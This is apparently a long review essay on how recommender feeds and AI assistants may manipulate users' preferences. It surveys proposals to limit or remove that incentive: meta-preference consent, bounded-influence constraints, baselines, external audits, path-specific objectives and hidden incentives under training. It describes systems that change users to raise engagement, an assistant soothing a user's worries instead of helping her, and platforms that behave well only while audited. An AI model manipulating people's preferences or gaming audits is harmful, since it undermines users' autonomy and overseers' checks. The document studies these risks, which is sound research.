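- How does she feel about a preference she has now? Someone who enjoys a film and wishes she did not has a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise and wishes she liked it has the reverse problem.
- What would she like to prefer in future? She may feel guilty about a film without wanting to stop enjoying it. Ashton and Franklin call her wishes about her future preferences "conative preferences", and think it would be bad for a recommender either to change her against them or to prevent her from fulfilling them.
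- How is she willing to be changed? She may be happy to develop a taste by reading and practising but not by having someone work on her without permission. Ashton and Franklin call these wishes "preference-change preferences".

When Alice asks for fast food, the assistant could ask whether she has changed her mind about her health or just wants a burger tonight. If she says she still wishes she didn't want it, that current wish is a reason to follow her first instruction, and the assistant doesn't have to treat an old preference as final. If she says she has thought about it and no longer wants to live so carefully, her present meta-preference supports ordering the food.

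Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express meta-preferences directly. Its reward functions score what happens at each step, but not the change from one reward function to another. Derek therefore cannot say that he wants to be a poet but does not want to become someone who hates poetry. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model that let people score such changes might better represent personal autonomy.

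Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences should ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which tells people about a film's contents before they watch it. The recommender could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it reported that she seemed to like musicals from the 1970s, she could confirm this or correct an inference based on an unusual week.

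Consent for each item would be hard to put into practice, because a feed like the one in Dean and Morgenstern's model changes tastes through many videos, none of which has much effect alone. The feed would have to warn her about the overall pattern, for example with "If you carry on like this, you will probably care much less about politics by the summer." Probably few platforms could predict that for one person. The warning might also change her preferences, as survey questions can.

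Paul's work suggests that a user cannot learn from a description what a transformative change will be like, so she has to consent without some of the information that matters most. It can still be reasonable to ask for her consent, since people also agree to become parents without knowing what it will be like. Her consent shows that she is willing to take the risk, but it may be weak evidence of how she will feel afterwards.

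### Asking the person at the end

*Constructive Alignment* builds meta-preferences into the rules for a system. A system may try to improve the user's well-being, but only by policies that satisfy five constraints, one of which is "reflective endorsement". Let τ be the whole course of events, including how the user changed, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end. D(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back from θ_T, and is high if she thinks that some readily available alternative would have been better. A policy is admissible only if

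D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designer is willing to tolerate.

The constraint would rule out many ordinary failures. For example, if a feed has kept a user up until two every morning and she ends the year wishing it had not, the policy behind the feed is inadmissible. The constraint would also stop a system from turning Derek into a poet and leaving him that way, since he would look back with dismay.

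But the user judges the policy using θ_T, which the system may have shaped. If the system converts Bob and keeps him converted, he has no regrets in hindsight, so D is zero and the policy is admissible. If the system had tried to convert him and failed, he would have been dissatisfied, and the same policy might have been inadmissible. The constraint therefore shares the main fault of the final objective, which is that successful influence counts as acceptable.

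The system can also meet it by good timing. If the system stops encouraging Derek just before θ_T, his old ambition returns and he endorses his years as a poet.

A constraint is still safer than an objective in one respect. A system that maximises final approval gains from every extra point, while a constrained system gains nothing from reducing dissatisfaction further once it is below ε. But if a profitable policy leaves dissatisfaction slightly above ε, the platform can either change the policy or make users regret it less, and the second option may cost less. Alice's assistant took that option when it soothed her worries instead of improving her diet.

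*Constructive Alignment* mentions that a designer could instead require endorsement over a period of time. For Bob, that would help only if the period included time before his conversion, and then the designer would again have to decide how much weight to give the original Bob against the man he became. The paper also includes other constraints. One forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs on which a person's preferences depend, which would rule out converting Bob with false stories. Another, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast a system may change someone.

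### Can a system manipulate meta-preferences?

Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim to change a user's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her approval. They do not know how easy this would be but, citing Pettigrew, they are hopeful because meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. Changing that wish may take something as serious as a chronic illness.

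A system that works over years would not need such an event. Suppose a user's interest in politics is 10 on a scale of 100. She would gladly let it rise to 15, but the idea of reaching 60 appals her. If the feed asks to raise it by 5 points, she agrees. At 15, she has got used to following the news, and another 5 points seems reasonable. After ten such requests, she is at 60. She consented to every step because her meta-preference moved along with her preference, but at the start she would have refused the result.

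Asking about a still higher level of preference does not solve the problem. Ashton and Franklin allow for preferences about meta-preferences, and so on without limit, but a system that can affect one level may be able to affect the next. Most people also have no settled opinion about what they want to want to want, so a user who is asked will probably make up an answer on the spot.

Designers could instead record the user's meta-preferences before she starts using the system and require the system to follow them. In the example, she would have set a ceiling of 15, and the feed could not have led her to exceed it. But Alice did the same thing when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests. The system has had less chance to influence an older record, but the user is also more likely to have changed her mind since then for good reasons.

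One compromise would let her revise the record only after a break from the system. If a user raised her ceiling after two weeks without the feed, the platform would have better evidence that she meant it than if she raised it at midnight, halfway through a video. A break would protect someone like Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops. It would do less for someone whose values had changed permanently, because she would still hold the new values after the break.

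## Can a limit on preference change be written as a constraint?

A designer who cannot settle which of a user's preferences should count could still limit how far a system may move her. As a constraint, the limit would look something like this:

distance(her preferences with the system, her preferences under a baseline) ≤ threshold

To put this into practice, the designer needs:

- a representation of her preferences, such as a list of numbers for how much she likes cooking, politics and so on
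- a baseline, meaning the course her preferences would otherwise have taken
- a distance, which turns the difference between the two into a single number
- a threshold for how large that number may become
- a way to estimate the number before the system reaches users, since a platform that only measures the change afterwards has already caused it

What counts as a change depends on how preferences are represented. Suppose a user scores cooking at 10, politics at 9 and sport at 1. If politics falls to 2, her ranking stays the same, so a distance that compares rankings will be zero. If two topics scored 5.0 and 4.9 swap places, the same distance will be above zero, though she hardly feels differently. *Constructive Alignment* also separates preferences into layers, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and values. A feed could change a user's short-term wants a great deal without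 changing her values.

Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents face similar choices. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, review methods that subtract a penalty from an agent's reward:

reward for the task − λ × distance(actual state, baseline state)

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of change. The agents in this research break vases and pollute rivers, but some of the same difficulties arise when an agent changes a person.

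### Predicting what a feed will do to its users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that before releasing a new recommender, platforms estimate how it would change users' preferences. A trial could show this only by exposing some users to the change. Carroll and colleagues instead train a model of the user on platforms' existing records of what the feed showed each person and what she chose.

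These records contain choices and not preferences, so the method needs an assumption that connects them. Let u be the user's preferences and x an item, both written as lists of numbers, so that u · x is the value she gets from the item. Carroll and colleagues assume that her chance of choosing x is proportional to

(share of x in the feed) × e^(β u · x)

where β is how consistently she picks what she likes. If a feed offers cooking and politics equally often, and she values cooking 0.2 more, she picks cooking 55% of the time when β is 1 and 69% when β is 4.

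The model predicts a user's next preferences from her history. The choice rule turns this prediction into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the model until its predicted choices match the ones people made. To forecast the effect of a new feed, the platform uses the feed to select some items, simulates the user's choice with the model, adds that choice to the history and repeats. The average of many runs shows what people's preferences would probably become under the new feed.

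The forecast can be wrong if the choice rule is wrong. A user who starts picking politics more often may like it more, or she may just have become more consistent. Carroll and colleagues think that learning preferences without assuming a choice rule would be too hard. When they gave the model a moderately wrong β, its estimates were still nearly as good as the best possible ones, though a larger error made them worse. A wrong rule tends to predict choices less well, so a platform could try several rules and keep the one that predicts best. But better predictions will not help when two different sets of preferences lead to the same choices.

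A platform's existing feed may also have already pushed its users towards extremes, which would then become the baseline for any forecast that starts from their current preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second model to estimate, from a user's later choices, what her preferences were when she joined, and a third to estimate how a different feed would have changed them. These counterfactual estimates were generally less accurate than the forecasts.

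### Staying close to changes that seem safe

Carroll and colleagues name some preference changes that they more or less trust, which they call "safe shifts", and treat anything far from these as suspect, rather than trying to define a harmful change. They accept that this counts against some harmless systems because they want to be cautious.

The simplest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Since people's tastes also change without a recommender, Carroll and colleagues add "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes a user would go through if she knew about all the content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can observe such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one whose feed is random. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, since users may welcome other changes too.

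To measure how far a feed has moved someone from a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues take the items x that she chose and add up, over every step,

D = (u with the feed · x) − (u under the safe shift · x)

Suppose a feed has raised the value a user gets from a political video to 0.9, when it would have been 0.2 under the safe shift. If she watches ten of them, D is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7.

D only measures changes in how the user values the things she chose. Suppose a user at (0.8, −0.6) likes cooking and dislikes politics, and headlines she scrolls past move her to (0.8, 0.6), where she likes both. If she has only chosen pure cooking videos, she values them at 0.8 before and after, so D is zero.

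The training objective is engagement minus a penalty for each of the two distances, with weights ν₁ and ν₂. Because engagement also appears inside both distances, the terms can be regrouped:

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × value by her current preferences + ν₁ × value by her initial preferences + ν₂ × value by her random-feed preferences

Carroll and colleagues weight the three values equally, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. In effect, three versions of the user rate the same choices, and the system maximises the total. If ν₁ and ν₂ added up to one, the system would ignore what she wants now.

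### A simulation built to reward manipulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and most users start near 130°. Users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more consistently when they are near 270°. Consistent users engage more because they reliably pick what suits them, so a feed can increase engagement by moving users to 270°. It can do this because users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. With a random feed, they mostly drift towards 80°.

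Carroll and colleagues say they chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may not have this property. The simulation can therefore show whether a penalty restrains a manipulative feed, but not how manipulative real feeds are.

The data for the user model were 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, three-quarters of them for training and the rest for checking. To test the penalty separately from the model's errors, Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored feeds using the true rules of the simulation. These are the average total scores over 1,000 trajectories:

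| Feed | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon feed got the most engagement, but only from users whose preferences it had changed. The same choices would have had slightly negative value under those users' earlier preferences. The penalty reduced the feed's engagement by about 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic feed, and kept users' preferences much closer to both safe shifts.

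Carroll and colleagues add up each row and treat the total as a better guide to a feed's real value than engagement alone. The penalised long-horizon feed scores 16.05, against 6.33 for the unpenalised one. But the penalised feed was trained to maximise that total, so its high score shows that the training worked, not that the total measures real value.

The penalised feed also overshot, with its choices scoring 6.21 by users' initial preferences and only 5.28 by their current ones. This makes D equal to −0.93, although a true distance can't be negative. The objective keeps rewarding the feed for serving initial preferences even after the gap has closed. A designer who only wanted to prevent change could stop the reward at that point by counting any negative D as zero.

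When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised feed on the learned user model instead, it did almost as well under the true rules, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The model was less reliable for measuring D. For the unpenalised long-horizon feed in the table, it estimated an engagement of 5.58 and a random-feed score of 2.05, which puts D at about 3.5, when the true figure was about 8.6. A platform using these estimates with a threshold of 5 would have passed its most manipulative feed.

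Carroll and colleagues stress that the model still ranked the feeds correctly. A correct ranking is enough to choose the better of two feeds, but applying a fixed limit also requires knowing the size of the change. The training data were also unusually helpful, because in half of the trajectories the feed offered all kinds of content evenly four times out of five, which gave the model many examples of a nearly random feed. Few real platforms would have such records, and real users shown such a feed would probably close the app, which the simulated users could not do.

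### A cap and a budget

A penalty lets a system change people if it gains enough by doing so. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a strict limit instead, which they call "bounded influence". Let π be the system's policy, π₀ a baseline policy and θₜ the user's preferences at step t. The gap at step t is

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

and a policy is admissible only if

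Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

They describe the budget B as a limit on the total change and the cap δ as a limit on its speed. Neither description quite fits the formula. Suppose a user's interest in politics is a single number that would stay at 0 under the baseline, with B = 1 and δ = 0.1:

| What the system does to her interest | Gap at step 10 | Budget used after 10 steps | When the constraint forbids it |
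|---|---|---|---|
| Moves it by +1 in half of all runs and by −1 in the other half | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Swings it between +0.1 and −0.1 at every step | 0.1 | 1 | Step 11 (budget) |
| Raises it by 0.01 at every step | 0.1 | 0.55 | Step 11 (cap) |
| Raises it to 0.1 at once and keeps it there | 0.1 | 1 | Step 11 (budget) |

The only system that could run forever is the one that changes her preferences most. The formula averages her preferences before measuring the distance, so the system's effects cancel out whichever distance measure d is used.

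A single song might lead someone to a concert where she meets her future husband. Comparing two single lives would then count everything that followed as an effect of the music service, which is a reason to average over many possible lives. Lindner and colleagues warn that when small actions can have large and unpredictable effects, a penalty based on one imagined course of events may stop an agent from acting at all. They relay Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probability of each outcome with and without the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simulated environment for testing side effects, similarly uses the whole distribution of outcomes that inaction could produce as its baseline. In the first row of the table, comparing distributions would give a shift of 1 in every run.

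A comparison of distributions can still miss changes in preferences if it lumps different people together. If half of a platform's users like politics and half dislike it, and the feed reverses each user's preference, the overall distribution stays the same. To detect this, the platform would have to compare people who started with similar preferences.

The cap doesn't limit speed because Δ(t) measures how far the user is from the baseline, not how far she has moved since the last step. It allows a swing of 0.2 in a single step but forbids even a slow drift from going past the cap. To limit speed, the designer could cap the change in the signed gap from the baseline between one step and the next. A limit of 0.1 per step would prevent the swings and allow the drift.

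The budget has a different fault. It counts the same change again at every step. If a pupil comes to love poetry in September, she uses up more of the budget every week that she still loves it, even if she is glad of the change. Over 1,000 steps, a budget of 1 permits a lasting gap of only 0.001. The result also depends on whether a step is a video or a day, so a designer could make the same limit strict or lax by redefining a step.

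Once the budget has run out, the system can comply only by closing the gap, which may mean changing the pupil back. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back because the vase would have stayed there in the baseline world. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that an agent compared with a world in which it never acted should undo its past effects as far as possible, even if doing so causes harm. A budget that counted only new changes would let the pupil keep her poetry, but it would also let a system keep the results of any manipulation already counted against the budget.

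### Limiting false beliefs

Kanwal and Tran have a separate constraint for beliefs, called "epistemic integrity". For every belief b that influences the user's preferences, it requires

expected error of b at the next step ≤ error of b now

One way to measure the error is to square the difference between the probability she gives a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Suppose the council has no plan to close her children's school, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that it does. Her error is 0.2² = 0.04. If a feed full of rumours raises her estimate to 60%, her error rises to 0.36, which breaks the constraint.

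This constraint avoids one weakness of bounded influence, since it allows changes for the better. But it has no baseline, so if a neighbour tells her the rumour while she is using an honest chatbot, her error rises and the chatbot violates the constraint. Comparing her error with what it would have been without the chatbot would fix this.

Selective truth is a harder problem, because the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her diet could have met this constraint by telling her only comforting truths. Kanwal and Tran also restrict the constraint to factual errors, so it doesn't apply to moral disagreements. They advise caution where the evidence is limited, but someone still has to decide what the facts are.

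The two constraints can also conflict. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students based some preferences about education on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting the theories changed the preferences. A chatbot that made the same corrections would satisfy epistemic integrity while using up its influence budget. A designer could exempt changes that come from learning the truth, but would then need to distinguish them from changes in taste, which is difficult even in a well-run experiment.

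### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on a system. Suppose a pupil starts the year with an interest in poetry of 10 out of 100. One AI tutor raises it to 50, and another leaves it at 12:

| Baseline | Her interest under the baseline | Gap for the first tutor | Gap for the second tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences at the start | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| No system | 12 | 38 | 0 |
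| Random reading | 15 | 35 | 3 |
| A good human tutor | 60 | 10 | 48 |

A threshold of 20 would rule out the tutor that taught her to like poetry under the first three baselines, and the tutor that did not under the human baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing educational systems with a human tutor, and accept that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of life.

A constraint that measures change from a user's initial preferences treats every later change as suspect, even those that come from growing up. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that an agent with this kind of baseline can be penalized because the hands of a clock have moved. *Low Impact Agency* adds that such an agent has a reason to interfere with other people to keep things as they were. Dean and Morgenstern's algorithm, which is designed to keep users' tastes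 fixed, has the same drawback.

A "no system" baseline isn't neutral, because someone who doesn't use a feed might read, watch television or open a rival app instead, and each would shape her differently. Using this baseline also means assuming that the life she would otherwise have led is a good enough standard. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Doing nothing can also be unsafe once a system is in use. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a highway, which would crash if it stopped acting. A chatbot that stopped replying halfway through a conversation with someone in distress would also affect her.

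A random feed removes the platform's choices, but it still reflects the choices of the people who make the content. If people upload a million gambling clips to a video site overnight, a random feed will be full of them, and a taste for gambling will count as part of the "natural" course of people's preferences. A platform that used this baseline would treat whatever people happen to upload as a fair selection. Carroll and colleagues' original ideal, a user who knows about everything and chooses freely, avoids this problem, but nobody can collect data on such a user. The case of the unhappy poet also showed that the preferences someone would have had anyway may not be a good guide to what a system should do.

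Comparison with a human tutor involves the most explicit value judgement, since it assumes that teachers' influence on pupils is roughly what it should be. That may be reasonable for a poetry class. It is less obvious which person a video feed should resemble, because a librarian, a newspaper editor and a friend with similar tastes would recommend different things for different reasons.

Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation introduces a "stepwise inaction" baseline, which is reset at every step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. This gives the agent no reason to put the vase back, because the effects of its earlier actions no longer count. Ignoring earlier effects would be dangerous for preferences, because a feed could raise someone's interest in politics from 10 to 60 in steps of 5 without ever being more than 5 points from its baseline.

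### Measuring the feed instead of the person

Because preferences are hard to observe, an auditor could compare feeds instead of measuring users' preferences. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) argues that two feeds should count as similar if they lead users to similar decisions, even if the content differs. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) turns this into a test against a "baseline feed" of content the user has agreed to see, such as the newest posts from accounts she follows.

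In the audit, the platform runs both its own algorithm and the baseline algorithm for a made-up user. The auditor fits a simple statistical model to each feed and compares the results. If the feeds differ by more than chance would explain, the platform fails. The auditor never sees how the algorithm works or what any real user thinks or does. In theory, if the platform passes, nobody could confidently tell from a user's later decisions which feed she had seen.

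The threshold in this test depends on how long the feeds are. Suppose the auditor looks only at the share of political posts and tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm. The share is 20% in the baseline feed and 40% in the platform's. The platform passes if each feed has 30 posts but fails if each has 40, even though the shares are the same. The test measures how sure the auditor can be that the two feeds differ, not how much the difference matters.

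Cen and colleagues acknowledge that if a user enjoys conspiracy theories, her baseline feed will contain them and the audit will let the platform show her more. They recommend adding other rules for outcomes that everyone agrees are bad. The platform's influence can also shift the baseline over time. For example, X's ranked feed changed which accounts people followed, and an audit that started afterwards would have treated those accounts as the users' own choice.

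Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, object that a test at a single moment lets a platform behave well only while it is being audited. Their own audit follows feeds over time. It also averages the feeds' influence over many users, whereas Cen and colleagues design their test to protect a hypothetical "most gullible" user, on the assumption that a feed that is safe for her is safe for everyone.

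They average over users for practical reasons. Anyone could create fake accounts that behave more gullibly than any real person, and a hypothetical user may be so gullible that the auditor raises repeated false alarms. A strict limit set for such a user would also stop everyone else from changing their opinions slowly and naturally. But an average can hide large effects on a few people, such as the 2% whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out. One compromise would be to limit how many people's preferences a feed may change by more than a set amount, though a platform could enforce this only with good estimates for individual users.

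### Setting the threshold

Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Kanwal and Tran say how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran leave B, δ, the distance and the baseline open, adding only that requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence.

Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty with the right λ leads to the same behaviour as a fixed limit. But the right λ depends on how much the system gains by changing preferences. If the penalty is 3 points per unit of change and each unit brings in 2 points of engagement, a feed won't change users' preferences. If a new kind of video brings in 4 points per unit, the same penalty will no longer stop the feed, but a fixed limit still would.

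Designers often find λ by trial and error, starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that one small reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. A platform tuning λ on a live feed would discover that harm through its effect on users.

A threshold also treats all changes of the same size alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no value of λ will correct this. Similarly, a feed with a limit on preference change would favor giving someone a mild taste for gambling over a passion for poetry. The designer could weight some changes more heavily, but choosing the weights means deciding which changes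 are bad, a decision the limit was supposed to avoid.

Users might instead set limits for themselves. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person whose innate opinion keeps pulling her back while the feed pulls her away. In this model, she returns to her innate opinion if she gradually stops clicking. She can also choose the largest drift she will accept and reduce her clicking only as far as that limit requires, so that she still enjoys the platform.

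A user who tries to limit the change herself may have to give up the feed. In the model in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), where users also influence one another, a user who resists the drift in her opinion eventually stops clicking altogether. This is worthwhile only if she cares enough about keeping her original opinion. She would also have to notice that she was drifting, and the people a feed changes most may be the least likely to notice.

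## Can a system be designed to gain nothing from changing opinions?

A system with a limit on how much it can change users' preferences is still rewarded for changing them. If a feed gets more clicks from changed users, it will change them as much as the limit allows, so a lot depends on where the designer sets the limit. The alternative is to give the system no credit for clicks that come from changed opinions. It would then gain nothing from changing them, and the designer would not have to decide how much change is too much.

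### Where the incentive comes from

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which map cause and effect, to look for unwanted incentives. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it maximises, and structure nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the system can observe the first node before it chooses. Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram of Alice and Bob's news feed is a causal influence diagram.

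In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a feed observes a model of a user's original opinions and decides which posts to show her. Its utility is the number of clicks, which the posts can affect along two paths:

- posts → clicks
- posts → the user's changed opinions → clicks

The designers want the feed to get clicks by showing her posts that suit her, but the path through her opinions also gives it a reason to change them. Everitt and colleagues call this an "instrumental control incentive", because controlling her opinions is a means of getting clicks. A system has such an incentive over a variable X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

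E[U with X as it would be after d] ≠ E[U]

where E is the average given what the system has observed and U is its utility. On the left-hand side, the system keeps to its policy, but X takes the value it would have had if the system had chosen d.

Suppose a feed can show a user either a month of political posts, which would give her strong political opinions, or a month of cooking posts, which would leave her opinions mild. Her click rates would be:

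| | With mild opinions | With strong opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 20% | 60% |
| Cooking posts | 40% | 30% |

The political posts would get a click rate of 60% and the cooking posts 40%, so the best policy is to show her politics. To test for the incentive, we keep the political posts but give her the opinions she would have had after the cooking posts. Her click rate drops from 60% to 20%, so the feed gains from changing her opinions. If she clicked equally often with either set of opinions, any change would be a side effect, and the test would show no incentive.

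Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive over X exactly when some path runs from the decision through X to the utility. A designer can therefore rule out the incentive without estimating any click rates. If there is a path, the diagram does not show how strong the incentive is, and it might be zero in a particular case.

### Counting the original user's clicks

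Everitt and colleagues propose to remove the path through changed opinions by rewarding the feed for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The designers train a separate model of the user's preferences, and the feed's score is the number of clicks the model predicts from her original opinions. In the example, those opinions are mild, so political posts score 20% and cooking posts 40%, and the feed shows her the cooking posts. Political posts could still change her opinions, but the change would no longer affect the score. The feed still scores higher by finding posts she would like.

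This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, excluding the effect of posts she has read since. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it alone.

A platform's ordinary records would not be enough to build such a system. Suppose newcomers click on 20% of political posts and people whom the feed has already made political click on 60%. If three-quarters of the recorded responses come from people the feed has changed, a model that cannot tell the groups apart will predict (20 + 3 × 60) / 4 = 50% for everyone. That is higher than the 40% it predicts for cooking posts, so the feed will show newcomers politics and change them too.

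*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises this objection in general terms. If the platform trains the model on past clicks, then how people's opinions respond to posts affects the model, and therefore the feed's policy. The original diagram does not show this effect because it is the same however the platform obtained the model. The paper concludes that such diagrams are reliable only if the rule for calculating the score does not depend on how people respond.

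A platform knows what went into its own recommendations, so in principle it could correct for them. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) considers new systems that leave out a feature the old system used to personalise recommendations. If the old feed showed politics mostly to people who had already watched a lot of it, and the new model ignores viewing history, the model will overestimate how much newcomers like politics. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar problem with chatbots, where a user's aims affect both the questions she asks and the replies she prefers.

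### Putting opinions off limits

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend the idea to systems that make many decisions over time. They first ask the designer to identify which parts of the system's surroundings are "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for them and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. For a feed, they treat users' preferences as delicate, since there may be no right ranking of political views and it may be unethical to build one into software. They do not treat users' loyalty as delicate, because they think it is fine for a platform to win loyalty through good service.

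Leaving opinions out of the reward is not enough to protect them, since a reward for clicks never mentions opinions either. A path-specific objective instead counts only those effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate part:

score of action a = U(a, π, Z after ā)

Here π is the policy the system expects to follow later, Z is the delicate part, and ā is a default action. The system calculates the total reward as if Z developed as it would after ā, and everything else as it would after action a.

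Suppose a political video would bring a user back for 12 videos tomorrow and raise her click rate on politics from 20% to 60%. A default video would bring her back for 10 and leave her click rate at 20%. If tomorrow's videos are all political, an ordinary objective counts 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 expected clicks. The path-specific objective counts 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, because it gives the feed credit for the longer visit but not for her new interest in politics.

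No experiment can measure this score beyond a single step. The same user would have to see the video and return more often because of it, while keeping the opinions of someone who had never seen it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore calculate the score in simulation, and suggest several ways to estimate the opinions she would have had:

| Method | Estimate of her opinions | When it works |
|---|---|---|
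| Policy baseline | What they would become under a policy the designer trusts | The designer can simulate the whole system well |
| State baseline | What a rule for natural change predicts | The designer knows how opinions usually develop |
| Fixed state | What they are now | Opinions change little |

The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action that the system is scoring, or the incentive to change the user's opinions returns. If it meets this condition, errors in the estimate do not restore the incentive. With a limit on preference change, a bad baseline can keep someone's preferences on the wrong course. With a path-specific objective, a bad estimate makes the feed miscount the user's clicks and choose worse videos, but the feed still gains nothing by changing her opinions.

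### What the method promises

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designer declares the person's position delicate and fixes it at "on the path", the agent calculates that the short way is blocked whatever it does, so it goes the long way.

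They then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and then took the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, because the agent responds to a changed world without having set out to change it. But its objective would not reward it for pulling the person out. Likewise, if a feed using the fixed-state method accidentally gave someone a taste for gambling, it would start from that taste when choosing the next video.

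The method is meant only to stop the system from using people's opinions as a means to its reward. Unlike the penalties and limits that other researchers have proposed, it does not try to keep those opinions the same. Farquhar and colleagues say that for this to be safe, the delicate part must also be "stable", meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling.

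They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But they also imagine a user who is most interested in content that would radicalise her. A feed designed only to interest her would radicalise her as a side effect. They admit that stability is hard to prove, although a single example can disprove it.

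Removing the incentive to change people also removes a reason to avoid changing them for the worse. In an earlier example, a reader clicks more on clickbait than on news until it destroys her trust in the feed. If her trust is off limits and the feed plans as if it will stay at its present level, clickbait always seems the better choice. An ordinary feed that planned far enough ahead would have protected her trust. The designer could avoid this problem by grouping trust with loyalty instead of with opinions, but the feed would then again have a reason to influence her trust by whatever means worked. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

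### Incentives that stay hidden until the training changes

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For a feed, this includes changes in who uses it as well as in what they like. Suppose half of a platform's users click on 60% of items and the other half on 20%. If the feed drives away the second group, its average click rate rises from 40% to 60% even though nobody's opinions have changed. Farquhar and colleagues do not treat loyalty as delicate, so their method leaves the incentive to drive users away in place.

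Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. Myopic training usually hides the incentive to change users, because the learner never sees the later benefit. But the incentive still exists, and a different training method may reveal it. As described earlier, Krueger and colleagues found that this happened when they repeatedly copied the best of many myopic learners, and sometimes when they used Q-learning.

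Krueger and colleagues also found this behavior in a system that only made predictions. It had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time. A single learner guessed zero. When the researchers trained a large group of learners and copied the best ones, the learners often guessed above 0.5, which worsened their current score but made their later task easier.

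Their explanation for Q-learning's failure shows how a learner can act on a long-term incentive without looking ahead. These were the rewards in the test, where the learner chooses whether to cooperate with its future self or defect:

| | It defects now | It cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in either row. But a learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets the top-left and bottom-right results, so defecting seems to earn −0.5 and cooperating 0. A feed could make the same mistake if it showed politics mostly to people it had already made political, because it would then overestimate how much everyone else likes politics.

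Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with "context swapping", in which many learners rotate through many copies of the environment. If ten feeds rotated among ten groups of users, a feed that spent Monday making one group more political would be replaced by another feed on Tuesday. The first feed would take the loss and the second would get the extra clicks, so copying the best performers would no longer favour this behaviour. In the simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, though with few learners and very frequent copying it still appeared up to 20% of the time.

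Swapping did not work well in their simulated news feed. Farquhar and colleagues later ran the same simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They found that swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in users' interests, but eventually made the feeds more accurate, and users' interests then drifted more than they would have without swapping.

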